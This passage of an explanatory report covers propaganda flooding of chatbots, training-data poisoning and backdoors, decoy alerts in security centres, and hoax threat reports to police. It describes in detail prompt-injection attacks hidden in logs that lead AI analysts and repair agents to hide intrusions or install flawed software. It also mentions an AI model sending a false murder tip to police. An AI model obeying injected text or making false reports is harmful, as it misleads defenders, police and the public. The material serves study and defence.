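The flood could matter even if the data-void explanation is right. The researchers note that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the topic, so its operators don't appear to be looking for gaps. But anyone who publishes 10,000 articles a day on every subject will fill many gaps by accident. Without Pravda, a chatbot might have found nothing and reported that, or found the Russian original Pravda copied. Lawfare, an American legal and security publication, argues that accidental gaps and deliberate grooming both occur.

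Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between 5% and 33.5%. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also complain that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers, so outsiders can't check the borderline cases.

Two experiments could better distinguish between these explanations. The first would test a model on the same question before and after a reliable outlet covers the topic. If a lack of reliable coverage caused the false answers, they should mostly stop once the new article appears in search results. If the model had learned the false claim in training, it should keep repeating it when its web search is switched off. The second experiment would remove the propaganda sites from the search results and check whether the answers improve. If they don't, those sites weren't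 needed to produce the errors.

### Measurements from 2026

For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that rates news sites, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Both models repeated a false or contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 20%.

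The researchers then blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for one answer with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The claims may have reached Claude through sites that weren't on the list. The sample is also too small to rule out a modest benefit from blocking.

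One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. Claude repeated the Russian defence ministry's claim but added that every report it found came from Russian state media citing that ministry. An OSINT pipeline should also trace articles to a shared source in this way. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence that Russia had taken the village to stating as fact that it had.

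Chatbots did better on claims that had already been fact-checked. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots one neutral and one misleading question about each of 15 false claims spread by Russia, China or Iran. NewsGuard had fact-checked every claim, either publicly or internally. The chatbots debunked about three quarters of the claims, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They left false claims wholly unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, although the AI summaries above search results did so more often.

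Demos tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, in English, German and French. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user about the sanctioned source, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim. One OpenAI model cited a foundation article as evidence that Ukraine was sending processed human meat to its troops. OpenAI replied that it had since retired that model, which had been available only to developers.

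| Audit | What the questions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 claims spread by Pravda | Repeated in 33.5% of answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions about Pravda's claims | Supported in 5% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 claims spread by three states | Not clearly debunked in about 25% |
| Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 50 claims from one Russian front | Endorsed or treated as legitimate in 16.6% |
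| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | Presented as true in about 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) |

The percentages don't form a trend, because the auditors used different questions and definitions of failure. NPR counted a muddled answer as a failure, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the false claim. Companies also fix the specific failures that auditors show them. After NPR shared its results, Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the failed queries. An auditor who reused those questions would find an improvement even if the underlying system were no better at judging sources.

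*Haversack of RAG*, a security blog post on flyingpenguin, accepts that chatbots go along with made-up stories roughly one time in six but doubts that Demos showed deliberate rigging. Demos found that 98% of the foundation's pages let AI crawlers copy their text without limit. That figure would be more informative if compared with the figure for ordinary news sites.

Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are more often wrong when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. The fairest reading of the dispute over Pravda is probably that both conditions matter. False articles are cheap to publish in bulk and fill the gaps left by reliable sources, but a good article on the same topic can remove much of their effect.

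But few people write such articles, and some propagandists try to waste their time. A Russian campaign called Operation Overload sends fake videos and posts in bulk to newsrooms, fact-checkers and researchers and asks them to investigate. This tactic, called decoy flooding, can work even if the recipients reject every fake.

### What reaches the training data

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training data. In November 2024, the archive held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site. A year later it held about 40,000, equal to about 0.002% of the roughly two billion pages in a single monthly crawl.

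Developers filter Common Crawl's archive before using it, so DFRLab tried to find out what got through. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the first sentence of known articles and checked whether the model completed the rest. The model reproduced a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

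Some networks kept their articles out of Common Crawl's archive by accident. The websites of Glassbridge, a network that spreads Chinese state media, load their articles with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive contains only empty pages. Pravda's effect on training remains untested by this method, because most Pravda articles appeared after the model's data ended in December 2023. DFRLab predicts that these articles will almost certainly skew future models, but its results don't establish this.

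A small share of the data can still matter in some circumstances. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained models on deliberately poisoned data to implant backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents in the largest training set as in the smallest, though the largest was more than 40 times the size. DFRLab gives the number as about 250.

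This doesn't mean that 250 articles can change what a model tells people about the war in Ukraine. An unusual trigger appears nowhere else in the data, so nothing contradicts what the model learns about it, but reliable articles about the war contradict the propaganda. Fewer articles may contradict a false story about an obscure village or laboratory, which would make it easier to implant, but Souly and colleagues didn't test that.

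The best evidence that state propaganda affects training comes from places where propaganda dominates the available text. In a study in Nature that NPR describes, models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers found similar patterns for other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls its country's newspapers can have this effect without publishing anything aimed at AI models, because it has already shaped much of the text in its language.

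DFRLab says full retraining is the only remedy once harmful material is in a model. That seems too pessimistic for ordinary false claims, since Wack and other researchers found that including fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve a model's answers.

### Invented institutes and journalists

Operations can also get past source counting by placing original work in real publications. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI described two such operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* and banned the accounts involved.

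The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, who offered editors articles about the conflict between the US and Iran. About a dozen mostly small and midsize outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under these names between July 2025 and October 2026, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write the pitches. If all seven had reported the same false event, a pipeline that counted bylines would have found seven sources, and one that counted outlets might have found twelve. Neither a duplicate filter nor a list of propaganda sites would have helped, because the articles were different and the outlets were real. Editors would have had a better chance of catching the fake journalists if they had insisted on a video call with each new contributor.

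The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They controlled it through an invented person and recruited local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the center published was these researchers' genuine work, which could have made the center look credible to anyone who checked. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

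In an earlier case, a supposed think tank was easier to expose. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI banned accounts that promoted the think tank. It claimed to be based in Israel and listed prominent scholars as contributors. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the think tank's experts and found that 34 were copies, according to Cyber Security News. Searching for a few sentences from each article might have revealed the copying.

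The operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, in which they boasted of stories in the news and a response from a member of the European Parliament. Such reports are poor evidence of success because their writers want to impress. OpenAI investigated the claims and found that stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI also thought both operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before generative AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

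### Fake reports about cyberattacks

Security teams also collect written threat intelligence, which describes attackers' methods, malicious programs and the internet addresses they use. Defenders load some of it straight into their software. In 2021, Priyanka Ranade and colleagues adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to write false threat intelligence. When they added the false reports to a database that security software could query, the database began returning wrong answers. Experienced threat hunters also accepted many of the reports as true.

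GPT-2 is long obsolete, and current models can write far more convincing reports. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (2025) cites a later experiment, from 2023, in which Zheyu Song and colleagues used GPT-Neo. *Impacts and Risk of Generative AI Technology on Cyber Defense* (2023) cites work on protecting threat-intelligence systems from poisoning. It is unclear whether attackers have used the technique successfully outside a laboratory.

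Attackers would need a trusted channel as well as a convincing text. A security team that accepts reports only from known partners can ignore an anonymous blog, but its partners may read it. Suppose an attacker publishes a false report that a hospital's appointment server is spreading malware, and five threat-intelligence services copy it. A defender who blocks any address listed by three services would then block the hospital's server, even though all five listings came from the same false report.

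## Security operations centres, decoy alerts and AI analysts

Most of a security team's signals come from the computers it protects, and only a small part from threat-intelligence reports. Outsiders can add to these signals because a web server typically records every request it receives. A security operations centre (SOC) collects such records and looks for attacks in them. Its analysts had more alerts than they could examine long before generative AI, and decoys add to that backlog. Many centres are now trying out AI models as extra analysts. The models are fast and cheap, but an attacker can write log entries that change their conclusions.

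### Sensors, queues and tiers of analysts

Suppose an employee opens a malicious attachment. Monitoring software on the laptop detects that a document has started an unusual program. A network sensor matches the program's traffic to a rule for known malware. The login system records that the employee's account has signed in to a server for the first time. These records all go to a central SIEM (security information and event management) system, which stores them, applies its own rules and puts the resulting alerts in a queue.

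Ndichu and colleagues describe the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts. For the laptop, they might check who uses it and whether IT installed anything that day. They pass suspicious alerts to Tier 2 analysts, who investigate. Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and search for intruders that no rule has detected. The most junior analysts therefore usually make the first decision, and nobody else may ever look at an alert they close.

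Analysts can also make the correct decision too late. *SherAgent* (2026) examined 596 randomly chosen alerts from a working SOC and found that most attacks were over within four hours, though a few lasted up to a month. An analyst who opens an alert the next morning will often have missed the chance to interrupt the attack. More than half of the alerts had never occurred there before, so analysts had no earlier case to compare them with.

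### How many alerts, and how many are false

The best-known figure for false alerts, 99%, comes from the title of a paper that Alahmadi and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. They asked analysts about their work, so the figure reflects the analysts' experience and isn't a measurement. Many of the alerts that analysts called false came from rules that had worked as intended, but the activity they detected was legitimate. An administrator who logs in to 50 machines in ten minutes to install an update can look just like an intruder.

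The first section's figure of 0.01% for alerts linked to true attacks comes from Yang and colleagues, who measured it at one working SOC for a 2024 paper at the same conference. According to the summary in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which roughly 2 to 13 belonged to successful attacks. Failed attacks produced 27% of the alerts, and 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business reason. The share of false alerts therefore depends on whether these last two groups count as true.

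| Alerts counted as true | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks only | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Successful and failed attacks | 27% | 73% |
| Every correct match, including legitimate activity | 76% | 24% |

Companies that run SOCs for clients may use something close to the strictest definition. At the commercial centre that *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) studied, an alert counts as true if it leads to an incident report, and staff don't report most unsuccessful attacks. Alert volumes also differed widely between two of the centre's clients. A large educational institution with over 50,000 internal network addresses produced more than 28 million alerts, while an IT company with about a tenth as many addresses produced almost 500,000. The institution had roughly five times as many alerts per address, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

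*From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security work, finds no standard benchmark for alert volume. The reports it cites give figures from a few hundred alerts a day to well over ten thousand, and one puts the median organisation at about 100. Much of the difference from Yang's centre probably comes from the stage at which people count alerts. A sensor can match a rule thousands of times before other software groups the matches into one alert for an analyst.

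Survey figures are harder to interpret because respondents may be estimating, and the sponsor often sells a product to fix the problem. *Cutting the Fuse* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common claim that a typical SOC may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, more than 51% of them false. A 2015 survey by the Ponemon Institute for the security company Damballa gave almost the same volume, but for malware alerts alone. If that is the origin, the figure is more than ten years old and covers only one type of alert. Wu and colleagues also say from their own experience that a ten-person team can process about 300 alerts a day. At 17,000 a week, or about 2,400 a day, that team would leave seven out of eight unprocessed.

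### What tired analysts do

Analysts who can't keep up sometimes suppress a whole class of alerts. Suppose a rule flags unusual programs that read many files, and a backup program triggers it on 300 machines every night. An analyst adds an exception for the folder that contains the backup program. This stops those alerts, but the rule also no longer flags programs that an intruder runs from that folder.

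Hastily adding an exception to a detection rule can do more damage than hastily judging a single alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* points out that triage affects only the alerts a rule has already produced, while an exception permanently narrows the rule. An analyst who wrongly closes one alert may get another chance when the intruder does something else suspicious. After a bad exception, the same activity produces no alert until someone reviews the rule, and such exceptions tend to accumulate.

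Skimming by severity is quicker to undo, but it makes it easier for an attacker to choose which alerts to trigger. If an analyst has time for 30 alerts and the software has marked 40 as severe, the analyst never reaches the other ten or any of the less severe alerts. A patient intruder can try to set off only minor alerts. Someone sending decoys can instead trigger the highest-rated rules, which fills the part of the queue that analysts still read.

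Some analysts also accept the software's score for an alert without question, although whoever wrote the rule chose that score without knowing the company. A login from abroad may deserve a low score for a travelling salesperson and a high one for the account that pays salaries, but an analyst who checks only the score will treat the two alike.

Ndichu and colleagues suggest a measure for the effect of fatigue on judgement. If *Q*(*t*) is the share of alerts that an analyst classifies correctly after *t* hours of a shift, the loss of quality is

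Δ*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*)

An analyst's accuracy might fall from 92% at the start of a shift to 80% after seven hours. A centre could measure this drop by placing alerts with known answers in the queue at different hours. It would learn more this way than by asking analysts whether they feel tired, though the test alerts would take up some of their time.

### Decoys for the Snort detector

Two free programs from around 2001, Stick and Snot, automated decoy flooding. They targeted Snort, a widely used intrusion detector whose rules anyone could download. Each rule describes network traffic that suggests an attack. Stick and Snot used the rules to generate matching packets (the small units in which data crosses a network) that carried no attack. Anyone could use the programs to set off many alerts without knowing how to carry out an attack.

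The programs could also put false sender addresses on the packets, which let defenders recognise many of the decoys. Most internet services use TCP, a protocol in which two computers exchange three short messages before they send data. If the sender's address is false, the reply goes to the wrong computer and the exchange fails. Snort's developers added connection tracking, which let the detector ignore TCP packets that didn't belong to a completed connection. Decoys sent over UDP, a simpler protocol without an opening exchange, could still trigger alerts. Attackers could also make real TCP connections, but those revealed an address that defenders could block.

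Connection tracking worked because the decoys did not make real connections, which most real attacks need. An AI agent could now make those connections and imitate a whole intrusion, from the first scan to a series of failed logins, varying the details each time. Defenders would have to identify decoys some other way, such as by the fact that a decoy never gains access.

Stick, Snot and the countermeasure to them are well known, but there is little public evidence that intruders used the tools to hide break-ins. Successful cases would be hard to find, because an analyst who never opened the real alert can't report that decoys hid it.

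### Burying a warning in email

Attackers can also flood an inbox. MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the US nonprofit MITRE. Its entry *Email Bombing* (2025) describes a common technique in which a program signs the victim's address up for large numbers of newsletters that don't check who is subscribing. The resulting emails can hide a genuine warning, such as a notice that someone has changed the victim's password.

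As *Subscription Bombing* (2026) explains, spam filters usually let these messages through because legitimate organisations send them and their content is harmless. Email authentication checks whether a message comes from the domain it names, so a genuine newsletter passes. Asking new subscribers to confirm their address helps only a little, since the request is one more email. Alger (2025) reported research by the security company Darktrace on a user who received more than 150 messages from 107 domains in under five minutes in February 2025. Every message got past the filter.

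Defenders can detect the attack from the rate at which messages arrive, though not from the individual messages. MITRE ATT&CK advises them to look for sudden jumps in the mail reaching one person. Software could then hold mail from first-time senders for an hour while still delivering messages from the company's bank and security tools. A company could also send its most important warnings through a separate channel.

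Storm-1811, the one group named in the entry, filled people's inboxes with harmless spam and then posed as the IT help desk offering to fix the problem. A victim who accepts may install software that gives the attacker remote control of the computer. Email floods are therefore well documented as a way to start a conversation with the victim, but less so as a way to hide a break-in.

### Wearing out the person who approves

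Companies that let AI agents close accounts or change firewall settings may require a person to approve the riskier actions. An attacker can flood that person with requests too. MITRE ATLAS (2026), the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has had an entry on chaff (AML.T0046) since 2021. Besides decoy alerts, the entry now covers flooding an agent with minor events or with actions that need human approval.

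If each approval takes 30 seconds, 20 genuine requests a day take ten minutes. An attacker who triggers 600 more adds five hours, and the approver will be tempted to accept them without reading. The attacker can then hide the request they want approved among the others. Limiting how many approval requests one outside source can trigger would help, if the company can trace requests to their source.

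MITRE ATLAS rates the technique "Feasible", the lowest of three levels. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), that means someone has shown it to work in research. The next level requires a demonstration on a realistic system, and the highest requires a real incident. The entry cites no examples, and none of the defences in MITRE's separate catalogue is linked to it yet.

However, a similar attack on ordinary logins has succeeded. In 2022 an intruder who had an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor rejected the requests at first but eventually accepted one, according to Uber.

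### How an AI analyst investigates

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built an experimental AI analyst. It works in four steps:

1. A fixed database query counts the events in the surrounding logs and lists the most frequent rule matches and network addresses.
2. A language model reads the alert and these counts. It chooses among four prepared queries, may write one of its own, and picks words to search for in other logs.
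3. The model summarises the evidence in a separate call.
4. In another call, the model reads only the summary and decides whether the alert is malicious, benign or uncertain, or whether it needs a second round of investigation.

The verdicts were significantly more accurate than those of the same models without the workflow. The test was small, using two half-hour sets of logs from one web server, only one of which was recorded during an attack. A hundred investigations cost less than ten cents each on average with either of the two commercial models, compared with $5 per alert for the human reviewer in the first section's example.

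At ten cents an alert, investigating all 24,000 alerts from a quiet day at Yang's SOC would cost $2,400. Decoys that only waste people's time would then lose much of their effect. But attackers would have more reason to influence the verdict, and they could try to do so through the AI analyst.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

Prompt injection is text placed in material that an AI model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. SOC logs are an easy place to put it. A visitor to a website can set the page address requested and the browser name reported, and anyone who tries to log in chooses the username. If the server records these values and an AI analyst reads them, the attacker's text reaches the model in the evidence of the attack, without the attacker first breaking into anything.

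In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested how often this works. They generated artificial log entries for harmless activity and for attacks such as password guessing, then added one of four kinds of text to the malicious entries. These were direct orders to the model to disregard its instructions, messages falsely attributed to a person in authority, imitations of the log's format meant to make the analysis look already finished, and text that resembled encoded data.

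The analyst was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which had to classify entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang tested every combination of the four kinds of text, these three tasks and four levels of defence. This made 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious entries and 80 harmless ones.

In the weakest setup, the model received the entries as plain text with only a brief description of its role. The first defence put each field between labels and added a statement that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases before the text reached the model. The third used the labels without the filter and restricted the model's output to a few fixed answers, such as "benign", "suspicious" and "malicious".

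The table gives the average success rate of all the attacks and the rate for the most effective attack on each task.

| Defence | Average of all attacks | Best attack on classification | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Labels | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Labels and filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Labels and fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

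The averages overstate how well the defences work because they include two weak attacks. Direct orders rarely worked and text resembling encoded data never did, so an attacker would choose one of the other two methods. Against the most effective attack on each task, the filter did about as well as fixed answers on summaries and recommendations, and somewhat better on classification. With 120 entries per condition, differences of less than about 7 to 9 percentage points could be due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang didn't test the filter and fixed answers together.

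Fixed answers keep the model from repeating an attacker's words, but the model can still choose the wrong answer after reading the false claim of authority. The filter acts earlier but recognises only certain phrases, so an attacker can try others.

Summaries were the weakest point, perhaps because the model has to decide what to leave out. In one case, it described an obvious attack on a database as routine traffic. The misleading summaries in the 96% condition rarely gave an explicit verdict of "benign". Most omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. Software that checked only for an explicit verdict would have missed nearly all of them. In the workflow that Eilertsen and colleagues built, the last step bases its verdict on a summary alone, so it would have no original evidence to contradict a misleading one.

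These percentages probably don't carry over to the best models of late 2026, which are far more capable. Pandey and Bhujang's results show how quickly such evidence goes out of date. They wrote a simulated analyst based on earlier research, and it predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended classifier, but the actual rate was zero. A centre should test the model it uses with logs from its own systems.

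Hiding an intrusion is also harder than hiding one log entry. If an intrusion sets off three alerts and the injected text has an independent one-in-three chance of hiding each, it hides all three only about 4% of the time. An attacker who wants the model to do something harmful has better odds, because one success in many attempts may be enough.

### False explanations for computer faults

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that find and repair faults in a company's software. The agents read telemetry, which includes logs, performance measurements and records of how requests move through a system. Outsiders can't edit the telemetry directly, but they can add to it by sending requests that fail.

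In the attack, a program first explores a public website to find places where it can submit text. It then sends many faulty requests containing a believable but false explanation of the errors and a harmful "repair". The website logs the failed requests, including this text. The errors also set off an alert that prompts the repair agent to investigate. The flood of requests is meant to lead the agent to the false evidence, not to exhaust anyone.

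The researchers tested two types of agent, two OpenAI models, three applications and three harmful repairs, such as installing an outdated version of a program with a known flaw. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The agents proposed or carried out the harmful repair in 90% of the 180 trials. Another AI model judged whether each repair matched the attacker's aim, and the researchers checked 20 of its judgements by hand and found no errors.

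The success rate was 97% for a social network but 82% for a hotel-booking system, which recorded outsiders' text only as part of web addresses, where encoding garbled much of it. GPT-4.1 resisted somewhat better than GPT-4o, though the more sophisticated agent using GPT-4.1 still failed 82% of the time. Both models are now old. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) cautions that the study doesn't estimate how safe systems in actual use are.

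Ordinary prompt injections all failed in the setting that had been easiest to attack. The agent recognised 54% of them as malicious and ignored most of the others. The false explanations worked better because they offered the agent a quick way to finish its task rather than asking it to abandon the task. They also got past three existing tools for detecting prompt injection.

Requiring a person to approve the repair may not be enough. The agents often added accurate details to the false explanation, such as the exact version of the server software, which the attacker hadn't supplied. A reviewer who checked those details would find them correct and might trust the rest.

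### Removing outsiders' text

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, keeps outsiders' text from reaching the agent. Before a company starts using the agent, AIOpsShield sends a harmless marker word to every input it can find in the company's own application, then searches all the telemetry for the marker. An outsider could insert text wherever the marker appears.

A language model next writes a template for each type of record that contained the marker. The template separates the parts written by the application, such as the time and error code, from the parts an outsider controls. The researchers recommend that a person check the templates, since the model may write a template that doesn't match every case.

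When the agent later requests logs, AIOpsShield replaces each untrusted value with a neutral name such as "User 12". The same value always gets the same name, so the agent can still see that one user caused 40 errors. People can still read the original records. AIOpsShield created 84 templates for the social network, 132 for an online shop and 12 for the hotel system. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded.

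*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the defence did this without harming normal performance. The defence works well for repairs because an agent rarely needs to know exactly what a visitor typed to work out why a server is failing. It could miss an input that the setup phase didn't find, and an update to the application may add new inputs, so a company would need to repeat the setup regularly.

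The same defence is harder to use in a SOC, where the outsider's text is often the evidence. If someone tries to attack a database through a web form, the text they enter shows what they tried to do. Replacing that text with a neutral name would protect the model but also prevent it from recognising the attack. One compromise is to have a conventional detector scan the original text and pass the model only the rule it matched. That works for known attacks but gives up some of the flexibility that makes a language model useful.

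### Limiting what the model can do

A model that has to read hostile text can still be limited to a few actions. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built a system in which the AI analyst chooses from a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address or disabling a user, and supplies the address or username. It can't write commands itself.

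A separate program then checks that the action is on the list and that the value has the right form, so that a network address, for instance, can't contain extra commands. The program inserts the value into a prepared command and checks the result again before sending it to the affected computer. It also limits how many actions the system can take at once and how soon it can repeat one against the same target, so a burst of alerts can't cause unlimited responses.

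These checks don't detect when a valid command has the wrong target. For example, an attacker might manipulate the model into blocking an important customer's address. A company could reduce this risk by listing addresses and accounts that the AI may not block without a person's approval.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend similar limits on a model's verdict that an alert is harmless. The model should have to name the log fields that support the verdict, and it shouldn't recommend inaction unless a program can check that evidence. For example, if the model attributes an unusual login to planned maintenance, a program could look for the job in the company's maintenance schedule and reject the verdict if the only support is text in the username. Pandey and Bhujang would let the model advise on severe alerts but not make the decision.

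### Screening text and training models

Koutidis and colleagues also put a guard between the logs and the AI analyst. The guard is another call to a language model, which checks whether an entry only describes an attack or also contains instructions for the AI reading it. It lets through a record of a failed login, but not if the record also contains an order to the AI.

Without the guard, the model detected 50 of 200 hostile entries (25.0%). The guard raised this to 189 (94.5%) and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless entries. But three quarters of the hostile entries were requests from general collections of harmful prompts, placed inside text that looked like logs, and the rest were disguised versions of such requests. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the guard would catch the plausible false explanations that Pasquini and colleagues used.

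The guard also raised the median time per entry from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on a single computer, partly because a second check screened the model's answer. At that speed, one computer could handle roughly 6,100 entries a day, and Yang's centre would need about 22 computers on its busiest days. When a small model decided which entries needed the full check, the median fell to 0.18 seconds, but the system caught only 58% of the hostile entries.

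A blocked entry never reaches the main model. If the centre doesn't send blocked entries to a person, an attacker can hide a real attack by including text that the guard is sure to block. If the centre does, someone can put the same text in thousands of harmless requests and fill the human queue again. Grouping blocked entries by sender would help if they came from only a few addresses.

Developers can also train a model to resist injected text. In *SecureCAI*, Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer the good answer in 51,750 pairs of good and bad answers to hostile material. They report that successful attacks fell by 94.7% and that the model was 95.1% accurate on ordinary security tasks. The unprotected models had failed between 68% and 92% of the time, depending on the type of attack, much worse than GPT-4o mini's average in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. The two studies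 used different attacks, but the reduction may overstate how much a current model would gain, because the initial failure rate was so high.

### Checking the story against other evidence

A false explanation in a log is easier to expose with evidence the attacker can't fake. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends comparing several kinds of signal and taking independent measurements before acting on a claim. The applications in Pasquini and colleagues' tests had no fault, so a program that loaded the website as an ordinary customer would have found it working. A count of errors by sender would have shown that one source had caused most of them.

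A company also needs to find out how a wrong repair happened. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system that divides a diagnosis into four stages and records each one. Engineers can find the stage where the agent made a mistake, correct it and rerun the diagnosis from there. They could also use the records to find the log entry that misled the agent and check whether it had influenced any earlier repairs.

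## Police threat reports from hoaxers, chatbot companies and an AI model

Police who hear that someone is shooting in a school have to set off immediately and check the report on the way, whereas a company can often check its server logs before it acts on an alert. This makes police easy to mislead, and doubtful reports now reach them from several sources. Hoax callers use synthetic voices and recorded gunfire. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, looks for users who may be dangerous and reports some of them to the police. In July 2026, an AI model did something its developer had not intended when it sent a false tip about a murder to a police website.

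### Why police act on weak evidence

Sending officers to a reported attack makes sense when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the report is true, *H* is the harm a fast response would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of responding. Suppose *H* is worth $10 million and *C* is $10,000. Police should then respond whenever *p* is above 0.1%. Even if 99% of such calls were hoaxes, they would be right to answer every one. A hoaxer doesn't have to convince the police, only leave them unsure.

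Responding to a threat report can itself be dangerous when the officers are armed. Swatting, named after American SWAT teams, means making a hoax emergency call to send armed police to someone's address. In December 2017, a caller in California told police in Wichita, Kansas, that he had shot his father and was holding his family hostage. An officer shot and killed Andrew Finch, who had come to the door and had nothing to do with the call. The caller, Tyler Barriss, received a 20-year prison sentence.

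Dispatchers can look for supporting evidence while officers are on their way. A real gunman in a busy library should prompt dozens of calls within minutes, so a single call is suspicious. That test doesn't work for a private house, where there may be only one witness. It also becomes less useful once a university warns its students, because frightened people may report bangs or running crowds. These callers are sincere, but they are reacting to a warning that the first call prompted, so their reports don't independently confirm it.

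### Synthetic voices and hoaxes for hire

In April 2023, Vice's technology site, Motherboard, reported on a Telegram account called Torswats that sold hoax calls in a computer-generated voice. It charged $75 to close a school and $50 for a police raid on someone's home. Police arrested Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California, in January 2024. According to the US Department of Justice, Filion had made more than 375 hoax and threat calls in about 17 months, most of them when he was 16. In February 2025, a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

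At $75 each, 375 calls would have earned Filion about $28,000, but he made some of them for fun. If each response cost $10,000, the police would have spent $3.75 million.

The voice disguised Filion's own, which a listener might have recognised as a teenager's, but it did not hide the accounts and payments that investigators can trace. Older speech software also handled a dispatcher's questions poorly, because someone had to type or choose each answer. Current voice models can answer immediately and hold several conversations at once. A caller running 20 five-minute calls at a time could make 375 calls in just over an hour and a half.

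A hoax call may be convincing without a synthetic voice. In August 2025, callers falsely reported gunmen at about a dozen American universities as students returned for the autumn. Dispatchers heard what sounded like gunfire behind some of the callers. If those sounds came from a recording, they were synthetic signals, whether or not the voices were real. WIRED reported that an online group called Purgatory claimed responsibility.

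Synthetic images can also lead honest people to raise false alarms. In October 2025, police in several American towns warned about a prank in which teenagers used AI to add a homeless stranger to a photograph of their home, then sent the picture to their parents. Some parents called the police. The department in Salem, Massachusetts, said officers treat such a call as a burglary in progress. Software that detects synthetic voices would not help, because the callers are real parents.

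Rejecting every synthetic voice would also shut out callers who need a device to speak. Checking where the call comes from is safer. An emergency call from a mobile phone usually carries a location, whereas a hoaxer in another state often has to call the police station's ordinary number through an internet phone service. Dispatchers still have to send officers when a call arrives this way, but they can treat it as a warning sign and tell the officers about it.

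### How OpenAI decides whom to report

Chatbot companies see violent statements that the police would otherwise never hear. OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could ban accounts, and OpenAI might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It did not report people who threatened only themselves, because it considered their conversations uniquely private.

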